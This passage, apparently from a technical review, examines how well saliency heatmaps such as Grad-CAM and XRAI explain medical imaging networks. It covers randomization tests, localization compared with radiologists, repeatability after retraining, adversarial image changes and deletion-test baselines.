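Under the last step, a method passes if the whole interval is below zero and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided. Grad-CAM's margin of 0.005 on pneumothorax would be undecided. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.15 between patients, it would take about 3,500 films for the interval to exclude zero, compared with about 35 for a margin of 0.05.

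Most of the work is the additional training in step 3. The label test needs the same ceiling, so one set of retrained networks can be used for both tests.

### Three studies from 2026

Recent medical papers often include a weight test but leave out most of these steps. The table compares the childhood pneumonia study, a study of brain tumours on MRI and the cattle study.

| | Childhood pneumonia | Brain tumours | Cattle disease |
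|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4 per network | 200 | 24 for the head, 12 for the cascade |
| Random part | Selected convolutional layers | All weights | Head, then the pretrained network block by block |
| Measures | SSIM | SSIM, Pearson and rank correlation | Correlation |
| Ceiling | None | None | Two halves of a set of 25 heads |
| Floor | None | None | Another image of the same class |

*Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* used four correctly classified X-rays for each network, two normal and two with pneumonia. SSIM ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 for VGG-19 and from 0.05 to 0.43 for MobileNet-V2. For ResNet-50, it fell from about 0.5 when the top layers were randomized to below 0.15 when lower layers were randomized.

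A score of 0.48 is hard to interpret without a threshold. On the chest films of Arun and colleagues, Grad-CAM's threshold was 0.435 for one disease and 0.542 for the other, so a score of 0.48 would have failed for the first and passed for the second. Those thresholds do not apply to other networks.

Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, for brain tumour detection, in *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*. They trained Inception v3 on a collection of 253 MRI images and tested Grad-CAM on 200 images from another collection, half of them with tumours. They replaced every weight with a random value from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was 0.01.

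For the tumour images, the average rank correlation was 0.04 and the average SSIM was 0.33. For images without tumours, the averages were −0.03 and 0.24. (The paper's text reverses the signs of the two correlations, but this makes no practical difference for values this small.) The researchers had said in advance that scores near zero on all three measures would show dependence on the weights. The correlations meet that standard, but an SSIM of 0.33 does not, and there is no baseline to compare it with.

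The paper also shows individual cases from its own smaller test set. The map for one tumour had an SSIM of 0.024 after randomization, far below the average of 0.33 in the larger test. A reader who saw only that example would greatly overestimate how much randomization usually changed the maps.

The correlations also varied widely between images. For tumours, the rank correlation averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the values follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the tumour images had a correlation above 0.4, meaning the random network's map still looked fairly similar to the original. Others must have had strong negative correlations to bring the average down to zero.

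Coarse maps probably explain this spread. The rank correlation between two unrelated maps with $n$ independent regions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so a value of 0.44 corresponds to about six regions. An Inception v3 network with images of this size normally ends in a 5 by 5 grid, and neighbouring cells tend to have similar values, so six independent regions is plausible. With so few regions, a single pair of maps can agree or disagree by chance.

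The same problem affects the childhood pneumonia study. The feature counts it reports for ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 imply a 5 by 5 grid for both, and four such maps are too few to average out chance variation.

Valerio and Ticona used fewer images than Hassan and colleagues but had reference values for interpreting their scores. They trained 25 heads for each network, with different random starts and different subsets of the data. Maps from one half of the heads correlated at 0.950 to 0.983 with maps from the other half, which gave the ceiling. When they randomized the head, the only part of the network trained on cattle disease, the correlation fell to between 0.025 and 0.191. For two of the convolutional networks, this was below the floor.

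LeGrad's maps had a correlation of about 0.95 with a random last block, which is close to the agreement between working heads. The comparison made this failure easy to see, so the researchers illustrated their paper with the gradient–activation maps instead of LeGrad's.

Their ceiling is high, however, because all 25 heads shared the same fixed network and their maps had to be similar. Separately trained networks can differ far more, as the repeatability scores for chest films show, and would have given a lower ceiling. The cascade also used only 12 images, and the scores have no uncertainty intervals.

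Valerio and Ticona checked for blank maps. Fully randomizing one convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-M, gave an empty heatmap for 8 of the 12 images, and they left its score undefined. An empty map has nothing in common with the original, so a test that measured only the drop in similarity could have counted those eight as passes.

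## Do heatmaps that pass the test fall on the disease?

Passing a randomization test is a poor guide to whether a heatmap falls on the disease. Of the eight methods that Arun and colleagues tested on chest radiographs, XRAI located disease most accurately but failed the weight test on both collections. Smooth Integrated Gradients passed the weight test on pneumonia radiographs but had the lowest localization score. Grad-CAM has a better record on randomization tests than most methods. It also localized best of the seven methods in a comparison with radiologists, but was clearly less accurate than the radiologists for at least half of the findings.

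A faithful heatmap can still get a low localization score if the network based its diagnosis on something outside the marked area, such as a chest tube. None of the localization studies fully separates this explanation from errors in the heatmap itself, but several of their results suggest that the saliency methods are at least part of the problem.

### How a method can pass one test and fail the other

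The weight test compares two whole heatmaps. AUPRC depends only on how the pixels of a single heatmap rank inside and outside the expert's outline. If $P(r)$ is the precision at the cut-off where recall equals $r$, then

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\int_0^1 P(r)\,dr$$

Suppose a lesion covers 2 per cent of a film, and a random network's heatmap has its highest 2 per cent of values over the heart. If training swaps those values with the ones inside the lesion, only 4 per cent of the pixels change. The SSIM between the two heatmaps stays high, so the method would probably fail the weight test, even though it now localizes the lesion perfectly and its AUPRC has risen from about 0.02 to 1.

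Random noise generated from the network's weights passes the weight test but does not locate the lesion. If the lesion covers about 2 per cent of the image, about 2 per cent of the highlighted pixels lie inside it at every cut-off, so the AUPRC is about 0.02. The AUPRC expected by chance therefore equals the fraction of the image that the lesion covers. Comparing scores between diseases is risky because larger lesions raise this chance score for every method.

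### Pneumothorax and pneumonia

Arun and colleagues compared the heatmaps with two references. The upper reference was a network trained on the experts' marks. For pneumothorax they used a U-Net, which scores every pixel as diseased or not, and for pneumonia a RetinaNet, which draws boxes around suspected disease. They converted the boxes to a heatmap by giving each pixel the probability of the highest-scoring box covering it.

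The lower reference was the average mask. If $m_i(p)$ is 1 when the expert's mark on film $i$ covers pixel $p$, and 0 otherwise, the average mask is

$$\bar m(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i(p)$$

The average covers all the marks in the training and validation sets, which contained 2,133 films with pneumothorax and 5,411 with pneumonia. It shows where the disease usually occurs and is the same for every patient. Like the null maps in the cardiac CT study, it contains no information about the network or the patient's own film.

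| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest-scoring method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on experts' marks | 0.404 (U-Net) | 0.596 (RetinaNet) |

XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask, and it did so on both diseases. The other seven methods all scored lower than the mask on pneumonia films. On pneumothorax films, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the mask, and the remaining four were significantly worse.

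The heatmaps unsurprisingly did worse than the U-Net and RetinaNet, which were trained on thousands of expert marks, while the diagnostic network was trained only on a yes-or-no label for each film. That they also did worse than the average mask is stronger evidence against them. The mask also draws on expert marks, but it can locate disease only because disease tends to appear in similar places. Heatmaps do have the advantage that they can differ between patients. The average mask always covers both lungs, so it cannot show a clinician which lung is affected.

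XRAI beat the average mask modestly, closing about 31 per cent of the gap between the mask and the U-Net on pneumothorax, and about 41 per cent of the gap between the mask and the RetinaNet on pneumonia. Its accuracy also varied greatly between patients. Its pneumothorax AUPRC of 0.224 had a standard deviation of 0.240, and because AUPRC cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide means many films scored close to zero while a few scored very well. A clinician cannot tell from a single overlay whether it is one of the accurate ones.

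Every method scores higher on pneumonia partly because the target is easier. A box is a simple shape that includes some healthy tissue around the disease, whereas the pneumothorax outlines follow the air pocket pixel by pixel. Arun and colleagues think this also explains why Grad-CAM came second on pneumonia, since its smooth blobs fill a box well but spill over the edge of an irregular outline.

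They attribute XRAI's results to its use of regions, which follow visible boundaries in the radiograph. This helps if the disease also has a visible boundary, but it probably hurt XRAI on the weight test.

No method both passed the weight test and beat the average mask on either disease. On pneumothorax, the three methods that passed the weight test matched the average mask, and of the five that failed, all but XRAI scored below it. This is weak evidence of a link between the two tests, because two of the passes were borderline and Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the other two methods that passed. Pneumonia showed no such link, since all six methods that passed the weight test scored below the average mask.

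### Ten findings and a radiologist benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with radiologists instead of with other networks. Pranav Rajpurkar, the first author of CheXNet, led the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. The detailed figures below come from the July 2022 preprint.

The researchers studied ten findings in chest X-rays from CheXpert: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, oedema, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest), lung lesion, lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax and support devices. They left out pneumonia because doctors diagnose it from the whole clinical picture, not the X-ray alone.

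Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test films to provide the reference. *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley's news report on the study, gives their experience as 18 and 27 years. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings separately, and their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark.

The seven saliency methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, LRP, Eigen-CAM and occlusion. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in the last layer's feature maps, and occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. The researchers tested the first three methods on three architectures and the other four only on DenseNet-121. They trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each architecture.

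The study scored localization in two ways. Overlap was the intersection over union between the reference outline and an outline made from the heatmap with an automatically chosen cut-off. A different rule for choosing the cut-off gave similar results. Hit rate was the share of heatmaps whose highest pixel fell inside the reference outline. For this measure, the benchmark radiologists picked the one point that best represented the finding.

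The two scores can conflict. One heatmap for pleural effusion had an overlap of only 0.078 but counted as a hit. A radiologist's outline of an enlarged cardiomediastinum had an overlap of 0.682 but counted as a miss because the chosen point lay outside the reference.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, so the researchers compared that combination with the radiologists:

| Grad-CAM against radiologists | Overlap | Hit rate |
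|---|---|---|
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| No significant difference | 3 | 3 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Average shortfall (95% interval) | 26.6% (18.1 to 35.0) | 29.4% (15.0 to 43.2) |
| Shortfall for lung lesions (95% interval) | 76.2% (59.1 to 87.5) | 65.9% (35.3 to 91.7) |

Ridley gives the average shortfall in overlap as 24 per cent in the journal version, a small difference from the preprint.

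Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on overlap for atelectasis and consolidation, by 56.1 per cent for consolidation. This probably reflects disagreement among the radiologists more than precision in the heatmaps. Consolidation often fades gradually into normal lung, so two experts can draw different borders around the same patch, which lowers the radiologists' overlap score. Grad-CAM had no such advantage on hit rate, which does not depend on where the border lies.

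The radiologists had an advantage because they knew which findings were present before they began to draw. To compensate, Saporta and colleagues counted only films on which the network had also detected the finding. Using an ensemble probably helped the heatmaps, because single networks scored lower on overlap for all ten findings and on hit rate for six. A clinical product that runs one network might therefore fall further behind radiologists than the ensemble did.

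### Small, thin and scattered findings

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. The July 2022 preprint also lists findings that appeared in several places on one film, but the abstract of the August version omits them, so the effect of the number of locations is less certain than the effects of size and shape.

The problem is clearest for support devices, such as tubes and wires. The network detected them with an AUC of 0.969, one of its best results, but the heatmaps had an overlap of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357.

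Grad-CAM's coarse grid could produce scores like these even if the network used nothing but the device. Take a straight tube of width $w$ and a grid whose cells have width $c$. A heatmap that highlights exactly the cells the tube passes through has an overlap of about

$$\frac{w\,c}{c^2}=\frac{w}{c}$$

With heatmap cells 30 pixels wide, a tube 3 pixels wide gives an overlap of 0.10. Smoothing the enlarged heatmap changes this overlap somewhat, and bulkier devices such as pacemakers score higher. The hit rate is also lower for thin tubes, because the highest pixel can land anywhere in a cell that is mostly not tube.

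Small lung nodules present a similar problem. If a nodule fills a tenth of one cell, a heatmap that marks only that cell also has an overlap of 0.10. A radiologist outlining the nodule with a cursor isn't restricted to whole cells, and this difference may account for much of the 76.2 per cent shortfall for lung lesions.

Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM localized better when the network was more confident. Large, obvious findings probably raise both confidence and overlap, so the correlation alone does not show that, among findings of the same size, clinicians should trust the overlay more when the network is more confident.

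### Arms, hands and three-dimensional scans

The two reports on the Stanford MURA radiographs of the arm and hand give different impressions of localization, mainly because they use different scores. In the 2022 abstract, Venkatesh and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve, which ranged from 0.755 for Grad-CAM to 0.863 for XRAI, and called this reasonable. In the 2024 article, they reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranged from 0.438 for SmoothGrad to 0.590 for XRAI. Radiologists averaged 0.816, and the article concluded that every method was inferior.

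On Arun and colleagues' pneumonia films, the average mask had an area under the ROC curve of 0.886 without using any information from the patient's film. That is higher than XRAI's best result on arms and hands, so the ROC figures are less impressive than they look. An average mask would probably do worse on MURA, where the images range from fingers to shoulders and have no common layout. Neither MURA abstract includes a result for an average mask, so it is hard to judge how much of the localization came from the individual radiograph.

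The radiologists' score of 0.816 may also be somewhat too high. In the 2022 study, three radiologists drew boxes on the 638 abnormal test images, and a pixel counted as abnormal if a majority of them had included it. If the 2024 benchmark scored the same three radiologists against this consensus, each had helped set the standard, and an independent radiologist would probably agree with it less. The gap of 0.226 between XRAI and the radiologists is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

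XRAI had the highest localization score in both MURA reports, as it did on both chest collections, but it passed the weight test only in the 2024 report. The weight test did not help identify the method that localized best on these radiographs or on the chest films.

Localization can be even worse on three-dimensional scans. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) used Grad-CAM on a 3D ResNet as a baseline for its own method. In a blinded evaluation, a radiologist with five years of experience rated 150 of the Grad-CAM heatmaps, 50 from each collection. Only 37 highlighted the slice or slices that contained the lesion, and none accurately marked its core. With none correct out of 150, the true rate of accurately marking the core is unlikely to be above about 2 per cent. Only one radiologist rated the heatmaps, but a second would have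 to disagree a great deal to change the conclusion.

### When nobody has marked the disease

Many studies show heatmaps without any expert marks to compare them with. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026), a review, notes that researchers have widely used Grad-CAM to locate lesions on chest films. Grad-CAM is appealing partly because it needs only a diagnosis for each training image, whereas expert outlines are slow and expensive to produce. But without outlines, researchers often have nothing to check the heatmaps against.

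*Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024), a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, used both Grad-CAM and XRAI. The researchers examined a small selection of heatmaps from films that the network rated as probably abnormal, though some of the films were normal. They had no boxes marking the disease, and they describe this part of the work as primarily exploratory.

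*An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* (2026) drew boxes around the areas that Grad-CAM highlighted. The boxes look more definite than the heatmap but add no evidence, since they are derived from it. The paper acknowledges this and describes the boxes as approximate regions of interest. It also warns that a heatmap in a plausible place does not establish that the network recognized the disease, because normal anatomy or image artefacts could produce the same pattern.

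Researchers who study chest X-rays now have less reason to skip measuring whether heatmaps fall on the disease. Saporta and colleagues released a set of their expert outlines as CheXlocalize, and the 2026 review describes VinDr-CXR, a collection of 18,000 chest X-rays with boxes marking 22 kinds of abnormality.

### Is the network at fault, or the heatmap?

Experts mark the disease, but a network can learn from anything in the film that predicts the label. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which drains the air from a pneumothorax. A tube on the film implies that the patient has the condition, but much of the tube may lie outside the outline of the trapped air. For pneumonia, low lung volumes or signs of a portable X-ray machine suggest that the patient is in hospital, which could make pneumonia more likely. Such clues may be spread across the whole film.

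A localization score therefore mixes up two questions, what the network used and whether the heatmap shows it:

| | Heatmap on the lesion | Heatmap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Network used the lesion** | Faithful, high score | Unfaithful, low score |
| **Network used something else** | Unfaithful, high score | Faithful, low score |

If a network relies on chest tubes, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tubes and score badly on localization. A heatmap that highlights the lung instead can score well even though it misrepresents what the network uses. This second error is more dangerous for patients because the heatmap would reassure a clinician about a network that never learned to recognize the disease.

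However, the chest tube argument cannot explain why the methods scored differently in the 2021 study. For each disease, the study applied all eight methods to the same trained network and the same films, so the differences must come from the methods. On pneumonia, their scores ranged from 0.160 to 0.519.

It is harder to say which heatmaps were right. XRAI's heatmaps matched the diseased area better after training than with random weights. They also matched it better than the average mask did, so the improvement was not just a shift towards places where disease is common. The simplest explanation is that the network used the diseased area, at least in part, and that the lower-scoring methods failed to show it. But the network may also have used other clues, which would limit the score of even a perfectly faithful heatmap.

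Saporta and colleagues' comparison with radiologists is less informative on this point, and they say they cannot tell whether the model or the saliency method caused the poor localization. Counting only correctly detected findings excludes the network's missed diagnoses, but a network can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong evidence. Ensembles did better, which suggests that the networks cause some of the poor localization, but combining 30 networks could also even out noise in the heatmaps.

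The results for support devices are more useful here because the tube itself is the target. A heatmap from a network that relied on the tube should have scored well, yet support devices were among the worst localized of the ten findings. The heatmap's coarse grid is a more likely explanation than a network that detected tubes so accurately without using them.

The score also depends on what the experts marked. The MURA radiologists drew boxes around orthopaedic hardware, so a network that relied on a metal plate could score well. The pneumothorax outlines contain only the air pocket, so a network that relied on a chest tube would score badly, even though it too would be responding to a sign of treatment. A chest tube is valid evidence of a pneumothorax, but a heatmap that highlights it is of little use to a clinician, because someone has already diagnosed and treated the patient.

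New localization benchmarks do not necessarily settle the question. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) trained a network with built-in heatmaps on 223,414 CheXpert films, then used CheXlocalize to compare those heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary EfficientNet-B0. This shows which combination of network and heatmap localizes better, but a difference in score could come from either part because both change at once.

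One way to tell whether the network relies on chest tubes or the heatmap is wrong would be to measure overlap separately on pneumothorax films with and without tubes. If overlap were much higher on the films without tubes, the network's reliance on tubes would be a likely cause. A more direct test is to cover the lesion, then the tube, and record how far the prediction falls each time, much as Karimov and colleagues did with small cubes of heart scans. If covering the lesion lowers the prediction sharply but the heatmap highlights the tube, the heatmap is wrong.

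## Which failures can a randomization test not detect?

A saliency method that passes a randomization test may still produce dissimilar heatmaps for two networks trained on the same data, or a heatmap that does not change when a slight change to the image reverses the diagnosis. It may also highlight regions that did not influence the prediction. The test also cannot detect whether the network has learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of the disease. Studies have found most of these problems even with Grad-CAM, which usually passes randomization tests.

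### Retraining the network

Two networks trained on the same images can be equally accurate and still produce different heatmaps for the same patient, because each training run involves random choices, such as the order of the images.

Arun and colleagues measured the differences with SSIM. They compared two Inception v3 networks to test repeatability, and Inception v3 with DenseNet-121 to test reproducibility. As a reference, they compared pairs of the networks they had trained on experts' marks.

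| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the two Inception v3 networks | 0.889 and 0.907 | 0.936 and 0.940 |
| AUC of DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| Highest repeatability | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.836 (XRAI) |
| Lowest repeatability | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| Highest reproducibility | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| Lowest reproducibility | 0.169 (gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
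| Two networks trained on experts' marks | 0.976 (U-Net) | 0.802 (RetinaNet) |

The researchers set a minimum of 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, for both repeatability and reproducibility. On pneumothorax, only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM reached it for repeatability, and no method reached it for reproducibility. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed the weight test on these images but produced dissimilar heatmaps after retraining. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI reached the minimum on both measures, and Guided Backpropagation reached it only for repeatability.

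A fixed SSIM minimum of 0.5 is too lenient for XRAI. On pneumothorax, XRAI heatmaps of different patients from one network had an average SSIM of 0.631, compared with 0.643 for heatmaps of the same patient from two networks. After retraining, a patient's heatmap was therefore only slightly more similar to the original than another patient's heatmap. The gap was much wider on pneumonia.

The U-Net score of 0.976 probably exaggerates how far the saliency methods fell short. A pneumothorax fills a small part of the X-ray, so most of a U-Net's output is close to blank. This pushes the SSIM towards 1 regardless of what the networks learned. Each score also comes from a single pair of networks, and another training run might change it.

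Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, trained the same small 3D network ten times with identical settings. Their dataset contained 969 MRI scans from 344 people, 193 with Alzheimer's disease and 151 healthy. The networks' balanced accuracy ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. For each network, they averaged the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps of all correctly detected patients. Some networks' averages highlighted the hippocampus, a memory region that Alzheimer's disease damages early, and others did not.

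To quantify this, they divided the brain into regions with an atlas, listed the ten highest-scoring regions for each network, and measured how much the lists overlapped. They scored regions by total attribution, by density (the total divided by the region's size) and by gain (the patients' total divided by the healthy group's total).

| Average overlap of the top ten regions | Total | Density | Gain |
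|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |

Even heatmaps of pure noise would match the near-perfect overlap that LRP and Guided Backpropagation achieve when regions are ranked by total. Adding up absolute values would give the largest regions the largest totals, so the same ten regions would top every list and the overlap would be 100 per cent. Density is the better measure here because it divides each total by the region's size.

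Eitel and Ritter consider methods that give similar heatmaps after retraining "highly preferable", but a method can also be repeatable because it ignores the network, which is the fault randomization tests are designed to detect. An edge detector would be perfectly repeatable for this reason, and Guided Backpropagation, which partly copies the image, had the second-highest overlap in density. A good method has to give similar heatmaps for two trained networks that work in the same way and a different heatmap for a random network.

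The two networks may also work in different ways, in which case faithful heatmaps ought to differ. Thibeau-Sutre, Colliot and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks*, found evidence of this, also in Alzheimer's disease. Their network read maps of grey matter, the tissue that shrinks as the disease progresses. To explain it, they searched for the smallest smooth mask that would make the network classify patients as healthy. If $X(u)$ is the amount of grey matter at voxel $u$ and $m(u)$ is the mask, the altered scan is

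$$X'(u)=m(u)\,X(u)+1-m(u)$$

The scan stays the same where $m(u)$ is 1, and voxels become pure grey matter where $m(u)$ is 0, as if the lost tissue had grown back.

They then compared masks in two ways. First, they computed the cosine similarity of the masks' densities across 120 brain regions. Second, they applied a mask made in one setting to the network or scan from another and recorded the probability that the network still gave to Alzheimer's disease. A high probability means the mask missed what the network was using.

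| Masks compared | Similarity by region | Probability of Alzheimer's that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient, different scans | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Different patients | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Network retrained on the same data | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Network retrained on a different split of the data | 0.65 | 0.78 |

While tuning the method, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues found that applying masks to the network they were made for lowered its average probability to below one in a million. When a mask made for one network was applied to a retrained one, the probability was still 0.82. Applying a mask to a second network is a more direct test than comparing pictures, because it measures that network's output. The networks had similar balanced accuracy on the test patients (0.86 to 0.90) but did not depend on exactly the same tissue.

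The comparison with different patients is less reliable. The researchers made one mask per network for the retraining rows, but one mask per scan for the patient rows, using penalties on size and roughness that were 100 times stronger. Some of the gap between 0.80 and 0.69 could come from these differences. The networks also agreed at a coarser scale. For all five splits of the data, the five most heavily masked regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus, the area beside it.

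If networks differ this much, even a perfectly faithful heatmap describes only the network that produced it. When a hospital installs a retrained version of its software, the highlighted area on an old scan could move while the diagnosis stays the same, and a randomization test on either version would not detect the change.

### Small changes to the image

The linear model that Adebayo and colleagues used to motivate the weight test also illustrates a weakness in it. Its gradient heatmap consists of the model's weights, $w_i$ for pixel $i$, so the method passes, but the heatmap doesn't depend on the image. If someone changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

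$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this sum has about 50,000 terms, so changes too small to see can reverse the prediction without changing the heatmap. The heatmap still describes the weights correctly, but a clinician would see the same overlay for opposite diagnoses.

Heatmaps from deep networks depend on the image, but researchers can find images for which they behave almost as if they did not. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) trained DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 to detect five findings on CheXpert radiographs and tested seven saliency methods. In one experiment, they used an optimization algorithm to find small pixel changes that reversed the prediction while changing the heatmap as little as possible.

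The networks' average AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the method under attack. The networks now ranked almost every film with a finding below those without it. The heatmaps still had an SSIM of 0.76 to 0.88 with the originals, and the lowest value was for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121. Arun and colleagues had found SSIMs of only 0.435 and 0.542 between Grad-CAM heatmaps of different patients, though with another network. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1 to 2 per cent, but the heatmaps highlighted similar regions before and after.

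In a second experiment, the algorithm did the reverse, pulling each heatmap towards a square in the top right corner of the film while leaving the prediction unchanged. The AUC stayed at 0.88, but similarity to the original heatmap fell to between 0.32 and 0.54. Similarity to the square reached between 0.74 and 0.94 for every method except Grad-CAM, which reached only 0.65, possibly because its coarse grid cannot reproduce a sharp-edged target.

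Zhang and colleagues summarised both experiments with the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC). For film $i$, let $p_i$ and $m_i$ be the prediction and heatmap before the change, and $p_i'$ and $m_i'$ those after it. Then

$$\mathrm{PSC}=\mathrm{corr}_i\big(D(p_i,p_i'),\;D(m_i,m_i')\big)$$

where $\mathrm{corr}$ is the Pearson correlation over the films and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares each distribution with their average, $c=(a+b)/2$:

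$$D(a,b)=\tfrac12\sum_j a_j\log\frac{a_j}{c_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j b_j\log\frac{b_j}{c_j}$$

$D$ is 0 when nothing has changed. A heatmap can be treated as a distribution if its values are positive and add up to 1. A PSC of 1 would mean that heatmaps changed most on the films where predictions changed most, and a PSC of 0 would mean that the two changes were unrelated. The researchers considered values above 0.5 high. The PSC was at most 0.26 when they attacked the predictions and at most 0.13 when they attacked the heatmaps.

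These low values result partly from the experiment's design. A correlation needs variation in both quantities, and in the corner-square experiment the predictions barely changed on any film. If the calculation covered only those films, almost any saliency method would have had a PSC near zero. The AUC and SSIM figures do not have this problem and are the stronger evidence.

The team also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor. They had no access to its weights, so they altered films to fool three of their own networks and then gave the altered films to the prototype. Its average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6 per cent, while the SSIM between its new and original heatmaps stayed above 0.88. The abstract's phrase for this, "without affecting the saliency map", is slightly too strong.

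A drop of that size also leaves many predictions correct, and a good heatmap should stay the same for those. The relevant figure is the similarity on films where the prediction reversed, which the average does not isolate. The paper does illustrate four cases in which the heatmap changed very little even though the probability changed greatly.

To check that the changes were invisible, two physicians tried to pick the altered film in each of 270 pairs, after practising on 150 pairs with the answers marked. The physician with 15 years' experience in chest imaging was right in 121 pairs (44.8 per cent), and the one with two years' experience was right in 63 (23.3 per cent). *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2022) had presented an early version of the research without this reader study.

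Random guessing would give 135 correct answers on average, and between about 119 and 151 in 95 per cent of attempts. The more experienced reader's result is compatible with guessing, but the other reader's is far too low. This reader may have noticed a real difference and mistaken it for a sign of the original film, which would mean the changes were not completely invisible. Or the study may have counted undecided answers as wrong.

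An algorithm had to search for these images, so ordinary variation between X-ray machines is unlikely to produce them. The experiments show that a heatmap can stay the same while the diagnosis reverses, but they don't measure how often this happens in a hospital.

### Influence on the prediction

A randomization test cannot detect a heatmap that depends on the weights but highlights regions that hardly affected the prediction. On cardiac CT, Grad-CAM passed both randomization tests but ranked parts of the scan by importance no more reliably than noise did. Deletion and insertion tests can reveal this failure, but their results depend on how the experimenter removes a region.

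Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) measured this dependence with a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. In the deletion test, they removed patches 5 per cent at a time and calculated the area under the network's confidence curve, where a lower area is better.

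The researchers removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: black, white or the scan's minimum. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged and blocked the patch inside the transformer, so the network computed its output without that patch.

| Method of removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
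| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Minimum of the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies feature maps and gradients position by position, without averaging the gradients first.

With black masking, Grad-CAM scored only 0.008 better than masking patches in a random order, and the 95 per cent intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the margin was 0.176. Nearly all of the difference between these margins came from a change in the random baseline's score. The black patches were ten standard deviations darker than the average voxel, outside the range of any test scan. Covering almost any part of the scan with them probably disrupted the network, so a random order lowered confidence about as fast as a good one.

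HiResCAM's heatmaps scored slightly worse than random with black masking but much better than random with attention masking, so a researcher who used only black masking could have concluded that they were worthless.

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the type of removal, but the margins between the top two methods are very small. Gradient attention rollout led by 0.001 with black masking and trailed by at most 0.010 with the other fixed values, and the two methods' intervals overlapped throughout. There is much stronger evidence that the type of removal changes how far the methods beat a random order.

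The researchers also tested how much the methods gained from explaining one particular class. Grad-CAM normally explains the score for a single diagnosis, while some attention-based heatmaps are the same for every diagnosis. When they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and the new score's interval overlapped with that of a random order. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on this test therefore came from information about the class.

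The heatmaps' appearance was a poor guide to these scores. In the malignant example shown in the paper, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's heatmap was the most diffuse. But Grad-CAM tied for the best deletion score over the whole test set.

The study covers one task and one network, whose accuracy was only 0.57. Attention masking works only in transformers. With a convolutional network, the experimenter has to fill the removed region with something, and the choice of fill can distort the result.

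*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* ranked the methods quite differently on brain tumour MRI. It used a form of insertion test on more than 1,200 data points, where a larger area under the curve is better. Score-CAM came first with 0.084, XRAI came second with 0.033, and Grad-CAM scored close to zero, though even the best score is very low. Score-CAM had failed the label randomization test on retinal photographs and simulated EEG, so a method that does badly on randomization can still come first on a faithfulness test.

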